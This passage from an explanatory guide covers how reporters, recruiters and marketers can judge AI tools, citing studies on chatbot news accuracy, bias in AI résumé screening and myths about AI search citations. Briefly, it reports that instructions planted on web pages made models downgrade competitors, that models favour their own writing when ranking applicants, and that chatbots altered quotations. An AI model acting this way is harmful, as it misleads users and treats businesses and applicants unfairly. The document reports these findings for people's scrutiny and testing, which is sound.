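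A reporter should expect lower accuracy than these scores. When the researchers removed the answer options from a later day's questions, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 per cent for the best systems and 16 to 17 per cent on average. Accuracy in Hindi was 79 per cent, compared with 89 to 91 per cent for the other services, and the chatbots often relied on English-language sources with different details. BBC stories are also easier to find online than a local paper's.

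The researchers then changed small facts in the questions. Systems that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on the original questions scored 19 to 70 per cent on the altered ones, and the weakest accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. Reporters often ask about things they half remember, so this result may matter more to them than the original scores.

An earlier study, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), looked at whole answers. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. They found a significant problem in 45 per cent, most often with sourcing (31 per cent) or accuracy (20 per cent). Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant errors in the quotations. Perplexity, for example, changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts"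 to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.

The EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, still cites the 45 per cent figure, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports. The figure is based on products that companies have since replaced, so it is a poor estimate of today's error rate. It also isn't directly comparable with the 2026 results, because a chatbot can choose the right option and still cite a page that doesn't support it.

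Chatbots can also do better than the search engines people compare them with. In August 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on false claims spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and repeated them uncritically less often than the search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse. The results probably differ from those of the BBC test because fact-checkers had already written about many of these claims, whereas nobody publishes a correction of a detail that a reporter has misremembered.

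Suzgun and colleagues found that over 70 per cent of the chatbots' errors came from finding the wrong source or none. With the right source, they almost always answered correctly. A reporter can therefore catch most errors by opening the cited page and checking that it covers the right event, date and person. The exact wording of a quotation needs a separate check against the original.

### What labels tell readers

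A newsroom that allows AI has to decide what to tell readers. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested a short label on nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines marked "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. This was because they took the label to mean that AI had written the headline entirely, with no human supervision. The label had about a third of the effect of marking a headline "false".

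People also think less of someone who admits using AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants consistently trusted workers such as professors, managers and analysts less if they disclosed using AI than if they did not. Participants trusted them even less when a third party exposed the AI use. The experiments did not focus on newspapers, so the effect on a columnist may be larger or smaller.

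Surveys that Russell and colleagues cite found that 76 per cent of Americans consider it important to be able to tell whether a text is AI-generated, and that 56 per cent would have less confidence in an article if they knew AI had written it. A writer who expects this reaction has a reason not to disclose AI use. But as more readers use AI detectors, hidden use is more likely to be exposed, and exposure damages trust more than disclosure does.

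A label that says how AI was used can at least avoid the misunderstanding that Altay and Gilardi found. The *Financial Times* note on Hausmann's article explained that AI had condensed a longer draft before he submitted it, which is far more informative than "AI-generated". Such a note may not prevent the loss of trust, since Schilke and Reimann found that loss under several wordings. Russell and colleagues suggest that newspapers publish rules on which uses of AI need no disclosure (such as grammar checks), which need it (such as extensive rewriting), and which are forbidden.

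### Checks for an editor

The order of these checks matters, because the early ones often make a detector unnecessary.

1. When commissioning an article, send the writer the outlet's AI rules and spell out whether they cover drafting, rewriting, grammar correction and translation. Speak to a new contributor by video, and confirm their identity through contact details that did not come from the pitch.
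2. When the article arrives, check the quotations, references and links first, and contact at least one of the people it quotes. An invented interview is enough to reject it, whoever or whatever wrote the text.
3. If doubts about AI remain, run the complete text through a tested detector once and note the product and version. See whether the flagged passages are quotations or come from a press release.
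4. Ask the writer which tools they used and for what, and ask to see notes, recordings or earlier drafts. Do this before mentioning a score, so that the writer isn't simply responding to a number.
5. Compare the answer with the rule the writer received. If the doubt can't be resolved, decline the article without alleging AI use, and don't pass the suspicion to other editors as a fact.
6. Before naming another outlet's writer, find evidence other than a detector score. Put it to the writer and the outlet, give them time to respond, and claim no more than the evidence supports. "AI-written" is wrong if the evidence shows only that a model edited the text.
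7. For every fact that came from a chatbot, open the original source and copy any quotation from there. If no source turns up, leave the fact out.
8. If readers need to know about AI use, tell them what the tool did and who checked the result.

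## Screening job applicants

A recruiter with a thousand applications for one job may never open most of them. Software affects which ones the recruiter sees first, and language models increasingly score them too. Many recruiters assume that software is neutral because it is a machine, that a person reviewing its output will catch its errors, and that an unusually polished letter comes from either a strong candidate or a cheat. Applicants often believe that software rejects three quarters of résumés before anyone reads them.

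### What hiring software does

An applicant tracking system is a database of job applications. Recruiters use it to search and sort résumés and to track how far each candidate has got. Employers can usually set it to reject applicants who give the wrong answer to a required question, such as whether they hold a licence the job demands.

Older ranking tools look for words that the résumé shares with the job advert. A language model can convert the advert and each résumé into long lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that software can put the closest matches first. Alternatively, a recruiter can give the model the advert and a résumé and ask for a score. The model generates that score as it generates any other text, so a "78 per cent match" isn't necessarily based on a count of the candidate's skills.

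AI can also influence hiring before anyone applies. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 American recruiters who had used generative AI in hiring. Some used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, then to summarise the interviews. They still felt in control. One recruiter said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?"

### The 75 per cent claim

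The claim that applicant tracking software rejects 75 per cent of résumés before anyone reads them seems to have begun as advertising. The Interview Guys' *The ATS Resume Rejection Myth* traces it to a 2012 sales pitch by Preptel, a company that sold help with résumés. Preptel closed in 2013 and never published a method. Assaf investigated the figure after hearing a speaker repeat it and found no study behind it (*Your Job Application Was Rejected by a Human, Not a Computer*, 2020).

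The claim kept circulating after the company closed. A 2019 CNBC article used it in a headline and credited Preptel, according to HiringThing's *Applicant Tracking Systems Aren’t Excluding Job Applicants—People Are*. A careers page of the US National Institutes of Health, *The Resume Black Hole*, credits the same figure to TopResume, a résumé-writing service. Readers of that page would have no reason to suspect that the figure came from an old sales pitch.

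The main evidence against the claim is also weak. BetaNews' *Study debunks viral claim that AI filters out most job applicants* reports that the résumé-builder company Enhancv interviewed 25 American recruiters, and 92 per cent said their systems did not automatically reject résumés for format or content. The sample is tiny, and Enhancv sells to job seekers. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) does cite a 2024 survey in which 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review, but that is a share of companies, not of résumés, and it doesn't support the 75 per cent figure.

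The claim is closer to the truth about résumés going unread. Oregon State University's *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025) explains that tracking systems often show the highest-ranked candidates first, and that recruiters with many applicants may look no further. According to ClearanceJobs' *Recruiters Reveal ATS Doesn't Kill Your Resume, It's Overwhelming Volume* (2026), Enhancv's recruiters said that customer service and remote jobs often attract more than 1,000 applications within a week. If a recruiter opens 250 of 1,000 applications, 75 per cent go unread even though the software has rejected nobody.

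An applicant who fears automatic rejection may spend hours on fonts and keywords, but more than half of Enhancv's recruiters said that applying within two or three days of the advert appearing greatly improves the chance of being seen.

### Bias in language models' rankings

Some recruiters use AI because they distrust human judgement. One director interviewed by Surati and colleagues wanted to get "past the biases of my recruiters". Software has no personal dislikes, but a language model learns from human writing and can pick up the preferences in it.

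According to *BiasLab* (2026), a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan found that models favoured names associated with White people in 85 per cent of cases. That figure doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026. For each of about 6,000 entry-level job adverts, they made four pairs of candidate profiles. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. Each model was given one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering the candidate a phone interview.

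The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Ten of the 12 newer models tested on gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. In a field experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, human employers favoured White names by 1.6 points.

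The direction and size of racial bias depend on the model, so neither "AI is neutral" nor "AI is biased against Black applicants" is a safe general rule. An audit of last year's version may not apply to this year's. Gao and colleagues used a single prompt and switched off the reasoning that some models do before answering, so a commercial hiring product built on one of these models could behave differently.

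### Models' preference for machine-written text

Language models also tend to prefer applications that a model wrote. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 résumés written by people before chatbots became common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, picking the one it judged stronger.

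After adjusting for writing quality, the researchers found that the major models favoured their own summaries over human-written ones, with a bias of 67 to 82 per cent. They measured bias as the share of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the share that went to the human one, so a model with a bias of 82 per cent would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own summaries. Telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, reduced the bias by 17 to 63 per cent.

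The models saw only the summaries, which exaggerates the importance of style. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested what happens when the evaluator also sees the CV. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates, and nine of them scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writer gained 0.45 points on average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points. The gap between strong and moderate candidates, judged on their CVs alone, was 2.25 points.

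A small advantage can still matter near the cut-off. In the worst combination of models, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the model that wrote their letters. Letters from small models that run on an applicant's own computer did worst, so people who avoid paid services may be at a disadvantage. The study included no human-written letters.

Which evaluator was least biased also depended on the documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most biased towards particular writers when it saw only letters and the least biased when it also saw CVs. An employer therefore needs to test a model on the documents the model will see in practice.

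### Whether a person in the loop catches the errors

Employers often answer concerns about bias by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Wilson and colleagues tested this safeguard with 528 American adults recruited online. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, which helped the researchers exclude careless answers.

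Each participant first chose without AI, then completed three rounds with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had set how strongly these favoured White or non-White candidates. The table gives the results for high-status jobs:

| Recommendations | White share of recommended candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
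| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Recommended only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended only non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference when deciding alone, but they followed a moderately biased AI system's recommendations almost exactly. The recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor, and hiring experience made no clear difference. Participants resisted slightly when the bias was extreme, which suggests that some of them noticed it.

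This is automation bias, and the experiment helps explain how conscientious people can show it. When candidates are about equally good, a recommendation is a convenient way to choose between them, and no single choice looks wrong. The bias becomes visible only when someone counts the choices across many shortlists, which a recruiter reviewing one vacancy at a time doesn't do.

Most of the participants were not professional recruiters, and they had little time and nothing at stake. But interviews by Surati and colleagues suggest that professionals do something similar. One recruiter said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15 per cent of candidates an AI agent had approved, yet she still felt in control because she was responsible. Another saw no need to double-check the people her tool had filtered out.

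Better software may make people less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. The researchers called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Requiring only that a human make the decision is therefore a weak safeguard, as Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues.

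Recruiters can review more independently by judging some applications before they see any score. They can also read a random sample of low-ranked applications, since a reviewer who reads only the shortlist can't discover whom the software missed. If none of 30 sampled applications deserved an interview, up to about 10 per cent of all low-ranked applications could still deserve one.

### What a polished application reveals

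A cover letter used to give some information about an applicant because writing a good one took effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the value of written applications on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short coding jobs with a proposal and a price. Before chatbots were common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average improved the chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Tailoring also predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Once many people used AI, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the job would be completed.

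Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information at all. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These figures are model estimates, not counts of actual hires.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies the same website after it introduced a tool that writes cover letters. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52 per cent, even for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on workers' past ratings, which may make it harder for newcomers to find work. Overall hiring did not change measurably. Users who spent longer editing the tool's drafts received more job offers, so employers may still learn something about applicants from the details of their letters.

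AI help can make people's ability harder or easier to judge. In the experiments in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), evaluators made 4 to 9 per cent larger errors in judging people's expertise when those people could use ChatGPT. But evaluators became more accurate about writers from non-English-speaking countries, because ChatGPT helped the experts in that group more than the non-experts.

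Recruiters have noticed that cover letters and résumés have become less informative, and some now treat polish as a warning. In interviews by Surati and colleagues, one recruiter called bold words in a résumé a "yellow flag", and others distrusted a close match with the job advert or text that seemed "too polished". But advice on getting past tracking software tells applicants to match the advert closely.

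Recruiters who suspect that an applicant used AI may often be right, since most job seekers say they use it for their applications, according to research that Pagan and colleagues cite. But because AI use is so common, the suspicion does little to separate good applicants from bad ones. Most readers also do little better than chance at recognising AI writing, so a recruiter who rejects applications on this basis will turn away some people who wrote every word themselves and let through others who disguised their use of AI. Even a correct guess doesn't show that the applicant cheated, unless the employer has forbidden AI help.

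Some recruiters have gone back to "gut instinct" and judgements of cultural fit. Surati and colleagues warn that this may bring back the human biases that employers hoped software would remove. A polished letter is also a poor guide to someone's background. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI help made British writers of political paragraphs seem more educated, richer and more likely to be native English speakers. AI help may well have the same effect in job applications.

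If a job requires good writing, a short supervised writing task will show more about an applicant's ability than a cover letter. For other jobs, a recruiter can ask about a specific project in the résumé, check references or set a small work sample, and apply the same test to everyone on the shortlist, including those whose letters raised no suspicion.

### The employers' case

Employers have strong reasons to screen applicants with software. LinkedIn reported a 45 per cent rise in applications in a year, according to a 2025 *New York Times* article that Cui and colleagues cite. Reading 2,000 applications at one minute each would take more than 33 hours, and the recruiter's attention would flag long before the end. Without ranking, those who applied first might get most of the attention, which is hardly fairer.

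People screening without AI are also inconsistent. In a well-known experiment that Gao and colleagues describe, identical résumés received 50 per cent more replies with White-sounding names than with Black-sounding ones. Models tend to be more consistent. When Pagan and colleagues had AI evaluators score the same application four times, the scores were similar, and the evaluators agreed closely with one another on which candidates were strongest. A consistent system can still be unfair, but an employer can test it on thousands of résumés and change it, which is harder to do with a team of recruiters.

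The gains in practice are less certain. Recruiters interviewed by Surati and colleagues reported only marginal improvements in efficiency, and some had seen more new employees leave because they were a poor fit for the job.

### Mobley v. Workday and the law

The most important court case on hiring software has not yet established whether the software discriminates. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software thousands of employers use, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. The legal bar at that stage was low, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

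More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit against Workday. In summer 2026 the court let claims under California law continue and refused Workday an early appeal against a ruling on disparate impact, which means a practice that disadvantages a protected group even without intent. It also ruled that lawyer-client privilege allowed Workday to keep its own bias tests confidential, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

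On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the applicants' request for wider class actions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored the great majority of the applicants who joined. It also says that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

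These are one side's arguments, but the last raises a real difficulty, because an applicant who hears nothing can't tell whether a program ranked them low, a person rejected them, or nobody looked at the application. The hearing on both requests is set for 9 March 2027.

Discrimination law still applies to employers when they use software, whatever happens in this case. Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so they need formal assessment and continued monitoring, although these duties take effect in stages.

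### Testing with matched résumés

A recruiter can use the researchers' method to check a ranking tool. The recruiter starts with a few past vacancies and a set of invented or anonymised résumés that would fall near the cut-off, because the tool will probably accept the best candidates and reject the worst whatever their names. The recruiter then makes two copies of each résumé that differ in one feature that should not matter, such as the name or the year of graduation. Using several names for each group helps, since a single name can also suggest age or social class. To test for a preference for AI writing, the recruiter can have a chatbot reword one copy without changing any facts.

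Each copy then goes through the tool separately, with the same settings and documents as a real application, but outside the live recruitment system. The informative pairs are those in which only one copy reaches the shortlist.

Suppose the recruiter runs 200 pairs and 18 produce different results. If only the White-sounding name succeeds in 14 of those and only the Black-sounding name in four, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3 per cent of the time. That is a good reason to stop using the ranking and question the vendor. A nine-to-nine split would suggest that the tool is inconsistent, but not that it favours either group.

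A small test is likely to miss small biases. It would take about 1,000 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap like the one Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo, so finding no gap with 200 pairs doesn't show that the tool is unbiased. Testing many features raises the risk of false alarms. With five features that have no effect, the chance that at least one appears to matter at the usual 5 per cent level is almost one in four, so any alarming result needs a second test with new résumés.

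The recruiter can also use the same pairs of résumés to test the human reviewers. Each reviewer should see only one copy of any résumé, and half of the reviewers should see the software's ranking. If the two copies get different ratings only from reviewers who saw the ranking, those reviewers are passing on its bias. The recruiter should repeat both tests whenever the vendor changes the model or the employer changes the prompt.

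## Deciding how to use AI in marketing

Marketers, like job applicants, depend on software that determines whether anyone sees their work. The software's owners don't fully explain how it does this, and other companies sell advice about it. Four beliefs shape what marketers pay for: that search engines penalize AI text, that a brand has a rank in ChatGPT, that a trick will get a website cited by AI, and that certain words in a prompt improve any answer. Much of the evidence comes from people who sell tracking tools or advice, some of whom have written papers that look academic.

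### "Search engines punish AI text"

Google hires people to rate test versions of its search results and gives them a handbook. In January 2025 it added a passage about pages whose main content is almost all copied, paraphrased or AI-generated. Raters should give these pages the lowest rating if they show little or no effort, originality or added value, according to the trade publication Search Engine Journal. Stan Ventures, which sells search engine optimisation (SEO, the work of making pages rank higher), covered the change under the heading "Google Flags AI Content as Lowest Quality" and wrote that raters should give the lowest rating to mostly AI-made pages, "especially" unoriginal ones. But the handbook reserves that rating for pages that lack effort and value, and it applies the same rule to human copying. Google also says that raters' scores don't directly affect rankings.

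Google's policy on AI text has been fairly consistent. Google (2023) advised people to produce original, high-quality content, however they make it. Its current spam policy prohibits "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". Examples include using AI to produce many pages that add nothing and stitching together other sites' content. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results.

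A company's policy doesn't show what its ranking software actually does, and a marketer's own traffic can be misleading too. Suppose a shop publishes 500 chatbot-written pages in a month and its traffic falls. The owner may conclude that Google detected AI, but 500 thin pages by a hired writer could have broken the same rule. A fair comparison would use pages from the same site and month, on similar subjects, that differ only in whether AI helped write them.

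Marketers who believe Google penalizes AI text waste money when they pay for software that makes text "sound human" or discard a good page because an AI detector flagged it. Google's spam policy doesn't mention detector scores. Believing that Google doesn't mind AI text can cost more, because a marketer who generates a page for every possible wording of a customer's question is doing what the policy describes as spam.

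Google does have rules for AI-generated content in online shopping. Shops that upload products to its Merchant Center must include a marker in the metadata of AI-generated images and label AI-generated titles and descriptions. For other pages, Google only suggests that publishers consider explaining how they used automation, although readers may trust labelled text less.

### "We rank third in ChatGPT"

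A chatbot's answers vary by chance, and if it searches the web, it may also find different pages each time. People used to search engines, which return results in a fairly stable order, can easily assume that a chatbot has a similar list. Some tracking tools report a brand's position in AI answers, and a single screenshot can seem to confirm that such a list exists.

Rand Fishkin of SparkToro, which sells audience research software, and Patrick O'Donnell of Gumshoe.ai, which sells AI tracking, measured how much AI recommendations vary. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, hundreds of volunteers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search 12 questions in November and December 2025, seeking recommendations for things such as chef's knives, cancer hospitals and science fiction novels. They ran each question 60 to 100 times on each AI product,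 2,961 runs in total. When asked the same question twice, ChatGPT and Google each gave the same list of brands less than 1 per cent of the time, and in the same order less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

Some brands still appeared far more often than others. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), Fishkin reports that ChatGPT named the City of Hope hospital in 69 of 71 answers about cancer care, but put it first in only about a third of them. He concludes that positions are random and that marketers should ignore them. This goes a little too far, because in lists of eight, say, chance would put a hospital first only one time in eight. Still, marketers can learn very little from a brand's position in any one answer. A better measure is how often the brand appears, which is also what Gumshoe sells.

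Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) found similar instability in an academic study, *Don't Measure Once*, that repeated questions up to ten times on four AI search products. When the same question was asked twice within 24 hours, on average only 33 to 48 per cent of the brands named in either answer appeared in both. Schulte is affiliated with Aurora Intelligence, which supplied some of the data.

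#### How many answers are enough

Suppose a marketer asks a chatbot the same question in ten separate chats and it names the brand in six. The best estimate is that the brand appears 60 per cent of the time. If p is that share and n is the number of answers, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

Margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For six answers out of ten, this gives about 30 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent. For 60 answers out of 100, the margin is about 10 points. The next table shows how many answers are needed when a brand appears about half the time, which is the hardest case:

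| Margin of error | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| ±20 points | 24 |
| ±10 points | 96 |
| ±5 points | 384 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 |

Gumshoe gives similar advice. Fishkin reports that it recommends 490 answers for a margin of error of 5 points and 20 times as many for 1 point. But the 490 answers are spread over seven models, so someone who wants to know about ChatGPT alone has only 70 answers and a margin of about 12 points.

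Schulte and colleagues recommend running each question at least seven times a day and report a margin of 16 points for seven runs. They calculated this margin by drawing smaller samples from the same ten answers, and they say it is a lower limit. The ordinary formula gives about 27 points for the same brands.

Comparisons need even more data. In an example from Sielinski's *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), OpenAI's search product answered 200 questions about running gear. Tom's Guide received 9.5 per cent of the citations and Runner's World 6 per cent. The plausible ranges overlap (5.5 to 12.5 per cent and 4 to 8 per cent), so we can't tell from this sample which site the product cites more. Changes over time are just as hard to detect. If a brand's share rises from 30 to 40 per cent after a campaign, a marketer needs about 350 answers from before and 350 from after for an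 80 per cent chance of detecting the change.

Sielinski and Żatuchin each work for a company in this market. The first version of Żatuchin's *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) recommended fixed numbers of runs, but some of the figures behind them turned out to be synthetic data. The corrected version withdraws the fixed numbers and advises a small pilot, because some questions produce much steadier answers than others.

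#### Different wordings

When 142 people wrote their own prompts asking AI to recommend headphones for a relative who travels, hardly any two prompts were alike. Yet Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55 to 77 per cent of the 994 answers. Fishkin concluded that the wording matters less than he had expected.

*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) seems to contradict this. When researchers repeated a question word for word, the lists overlapped by 50 to 61 per cent. When they reworded it, the overlap fell to 13 to 29 per cent. Both results can be right, because individual lists may differ widely while the same few brands still lead over hundreds of answers. The headphone market also has a few very well-known brands. According to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*, answers were more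 consistent in small markets and varied widely in large ones, such as novels or creative agencies.

A tool that tracks one question measures how the brand does on that question. Presenting the result as the brand's share of the whole market is misleading, even if the tool repeats the question many times.

### "There is a trick to being cited by AI"

Companies now sell "generative engine optimisation", or changes to a website meant to get AI systems to cite it. One popular product is llms.txt, a text file that summarises a website for language models. It resembles files that search engines do read, so it seems plausible that language models would read it too. Google's page-checking tool Lighthouse even has an optional test for the file, but the test reports only server errors and doesn't show that any model uses it.

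Google (2026) announced a guide to its AI search features on 15 May. In it, Google tells website owners that Google Search doesn't use llms.txt and that they don't need to add special markup, break pages into small chunks or rewrite text for AI. Search Engine Journal points out that this applies only to Google's search. Google also has an interest in discouraging attempts to influence its results.

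The limited evidence on other systems points the same way. *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (2026) describes a test in which 15 AI tools each received a web address three times, and none requested the site's llms.txt file. It also cites data from Ahrefs, an SEO software company, showing that 97 per cent of about 38,000 websites with the file recorded no request for it in May 2026. Those sites were not a random sample, and neither result shows what happens if someone deliberately gives the file to a model.

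#### What controlled tests found

An influential 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues reported that changes such as adding statistics or quotations could raise a page's visibility in AI answers by around 40 per cent. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such changes on more than 16,000 documents, including product descriptions, news articles and web pages. The researchers gave a model a question and a set of documents, rewrote some of the documents, and checked whether the model then cited the rewritten ones earlier.

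Only three of 54 cases showed a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding a summary modelled on llms.txt to the top of each document moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places, whereas putting the product first in the set given to the model moved it up by 2.77 places. Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier paper mainly to what each team measured. For their headline results, Aggarwal and colleagues measured how many words of the answer were about a page, which can rise without the page being cited any earlier.

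Puerto and colleagues also found that the gains shrank as more competitors used the same method. A trick that helps one shop may therefore stop helping once a consultant has sold it to the others. Both models were small and are now old, but a larger test, *What Gets Cited* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. In its 252,000 trials on six models, topic match, price, date and position in the list mattered most, and formatting hardly mattered. The study's presenter works at Sprinklr, a marketing software company that has been testing a product based on the study.

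#### How a trick can seem to work

*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), an analysis of two million AI citations across ten thousand web pages, helps explain why such tricks seem to work. Overall, pages with structured data (code that labels parts of a page for machines), blocks of frequently asked questions or faster loading received slightly more citations. But among pages on the same website, the advantage disappeared or reversed. Well-known sites tend to have these features and also get more citations, so a consultant who compares cited pages with uncited ones will find the features and may sell them as the cause. The best on-page predictor of citations was how closely the content matched the question.

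Whether the AI system finds a page seems to matter a great deal. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) compared repeated answers to the same question and found that the odds of a GPT model naming a brand were about 15 times higher when the brand's own site was among the pages it retrieved. If a brand appeared in 20 per cent of answers without its site, that would mean about 79 per cent with it. This doesn't prove that the site caused the mention. A model may search for a brand by name because it is already likely to recommend it, and Fishkin believes that chatbots usually produce the list first and find sources for it afterwards. The chatbot's own explanation can't show whether the site caused the mention.

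Some tricks do work in the laboratory. Puerto and colleagues cite experiments in which instructions planted on a page made a model downgrade a competitor, and others in which specially constructed text pushed a product to the top. Google treats hidden text and attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam, so a marketer who tries either risks losing ordinary search traffic as well.

Before buying anything, a marketer should check that AI systems can reach the site. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear with a text preview. The site must also be included in those features in Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners. A wrong setting in Search Console can keep a good page out of the answers, and correcting it costs nothing.

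### "The right magic words improve any answer"

Marketers also collect phrases that supposedly make a chatbot write better, such as "please", a threat or the promise of a tip. The belief is partly true, because wording does affect answers. Telling a chatbot that an advert is for first-time buyers over 60 and must mention the two-year guarantee gives it information it would otherwise lack, whereas promising it $100 adds no information about the task.

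Promising AI models a tip became popular through social media. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) traces its test to a post claiming that a tip produced better answers. The researchers added a sentence to each prompt, either refusing a tip or promising one of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000, and ran the prompts on GPT-3.5 and three versions of Meta's Llama 2, all now obsolete.

In 2025, researchers at the Wharton School tested politeness, threats and offers of tips in prompts for difficult exam-style questions. None reliably improved overall accuracy, although a phrase could make the answers to a particular question much better or much worse. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reported improvements under threats, but warned that other factors, such as a more complex prompt, might explain them. A fair test would compare the threat with a neutral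 sentence of similar length.

An anecdote about adding a phrase to a prompt can become a rule even if the phrase does nothing. Suppose 1,000 people each compare one answer with the phrase and one without. Because answers vary, about 500 will prefer the one with the phrase. If everyone makes the comparison three times, about 125 people will prefer the answer with the phrase every time, and they have the most reason to post about it. As others repeat the tip, they leave out the model and the task, and someone eventually puts it in a list of prompts that work on AI in general.

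Adding a useless phrase to a prompt wastes almost nothing, but a company wastes more if it buys a course or prompt library of such phrases, or if its staff spend time on them that they could spend supplying facts and checking the copy. A phrase that helped one model may also do nothing for its successor, and people who rely on a prompt library get no warning when that happens.

### A test before spending money

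A marketer can check a seller's claim about AI citations with a spreadsheet and a few hours' work:

1. Collect 20 questions that customers really ask, from emails, sales calls or search terms. Leave out the brand name, and don't ask for a "top five". Fishkin found that people rarely ask for a set number, although tracking tools often do.
2. Match each question to a page on the website that answers it. Choose ten of the pages at random for the seller's changes and leave the other ten alone.
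3. Before changing anything, ask each question ten times in the chatbot that customers use most. Start a new chat each time, with memory switched off. Record only whether the answer names the brand or links to the page.
4. Make the changes, wait about four weeks and repeat the questions. If the results improve equally for both groups of pages, something else caused it, such as an update to the model.
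5. Compare the gain with the margin of error. With 100 answers per group in each round, the test will reliably detect only a gain of about 25 to 30 percentage points. A smaller promised gain needs more answers, and may not be worth the price.

For Google, the Search Console report on AI features is a better source than repeated searches. Google's spam policy prohibits automated queries to check rankings, so it is worth asking a tracking company how it gets its Google data. Marketers can also use Search Console to help test the belief about AI text, by comparing the search traffic of a few carefully edited AI-assisted pages with that of similar pages written without AI.

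Testing a magic phrase takes less time. The marketer runs 20 ordinary writing tasks with the phrase and without it, and a colleague who doesn't know which is which picks the better text in each pair. If the phrase made no difference, the colleague would pick the text written with it in 15 or more of the 20 pairs only about 2 per cent of the time. If the phrase passes, the marketer should test it again when the model changes.

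## Writing a public explanation that corrects a belief

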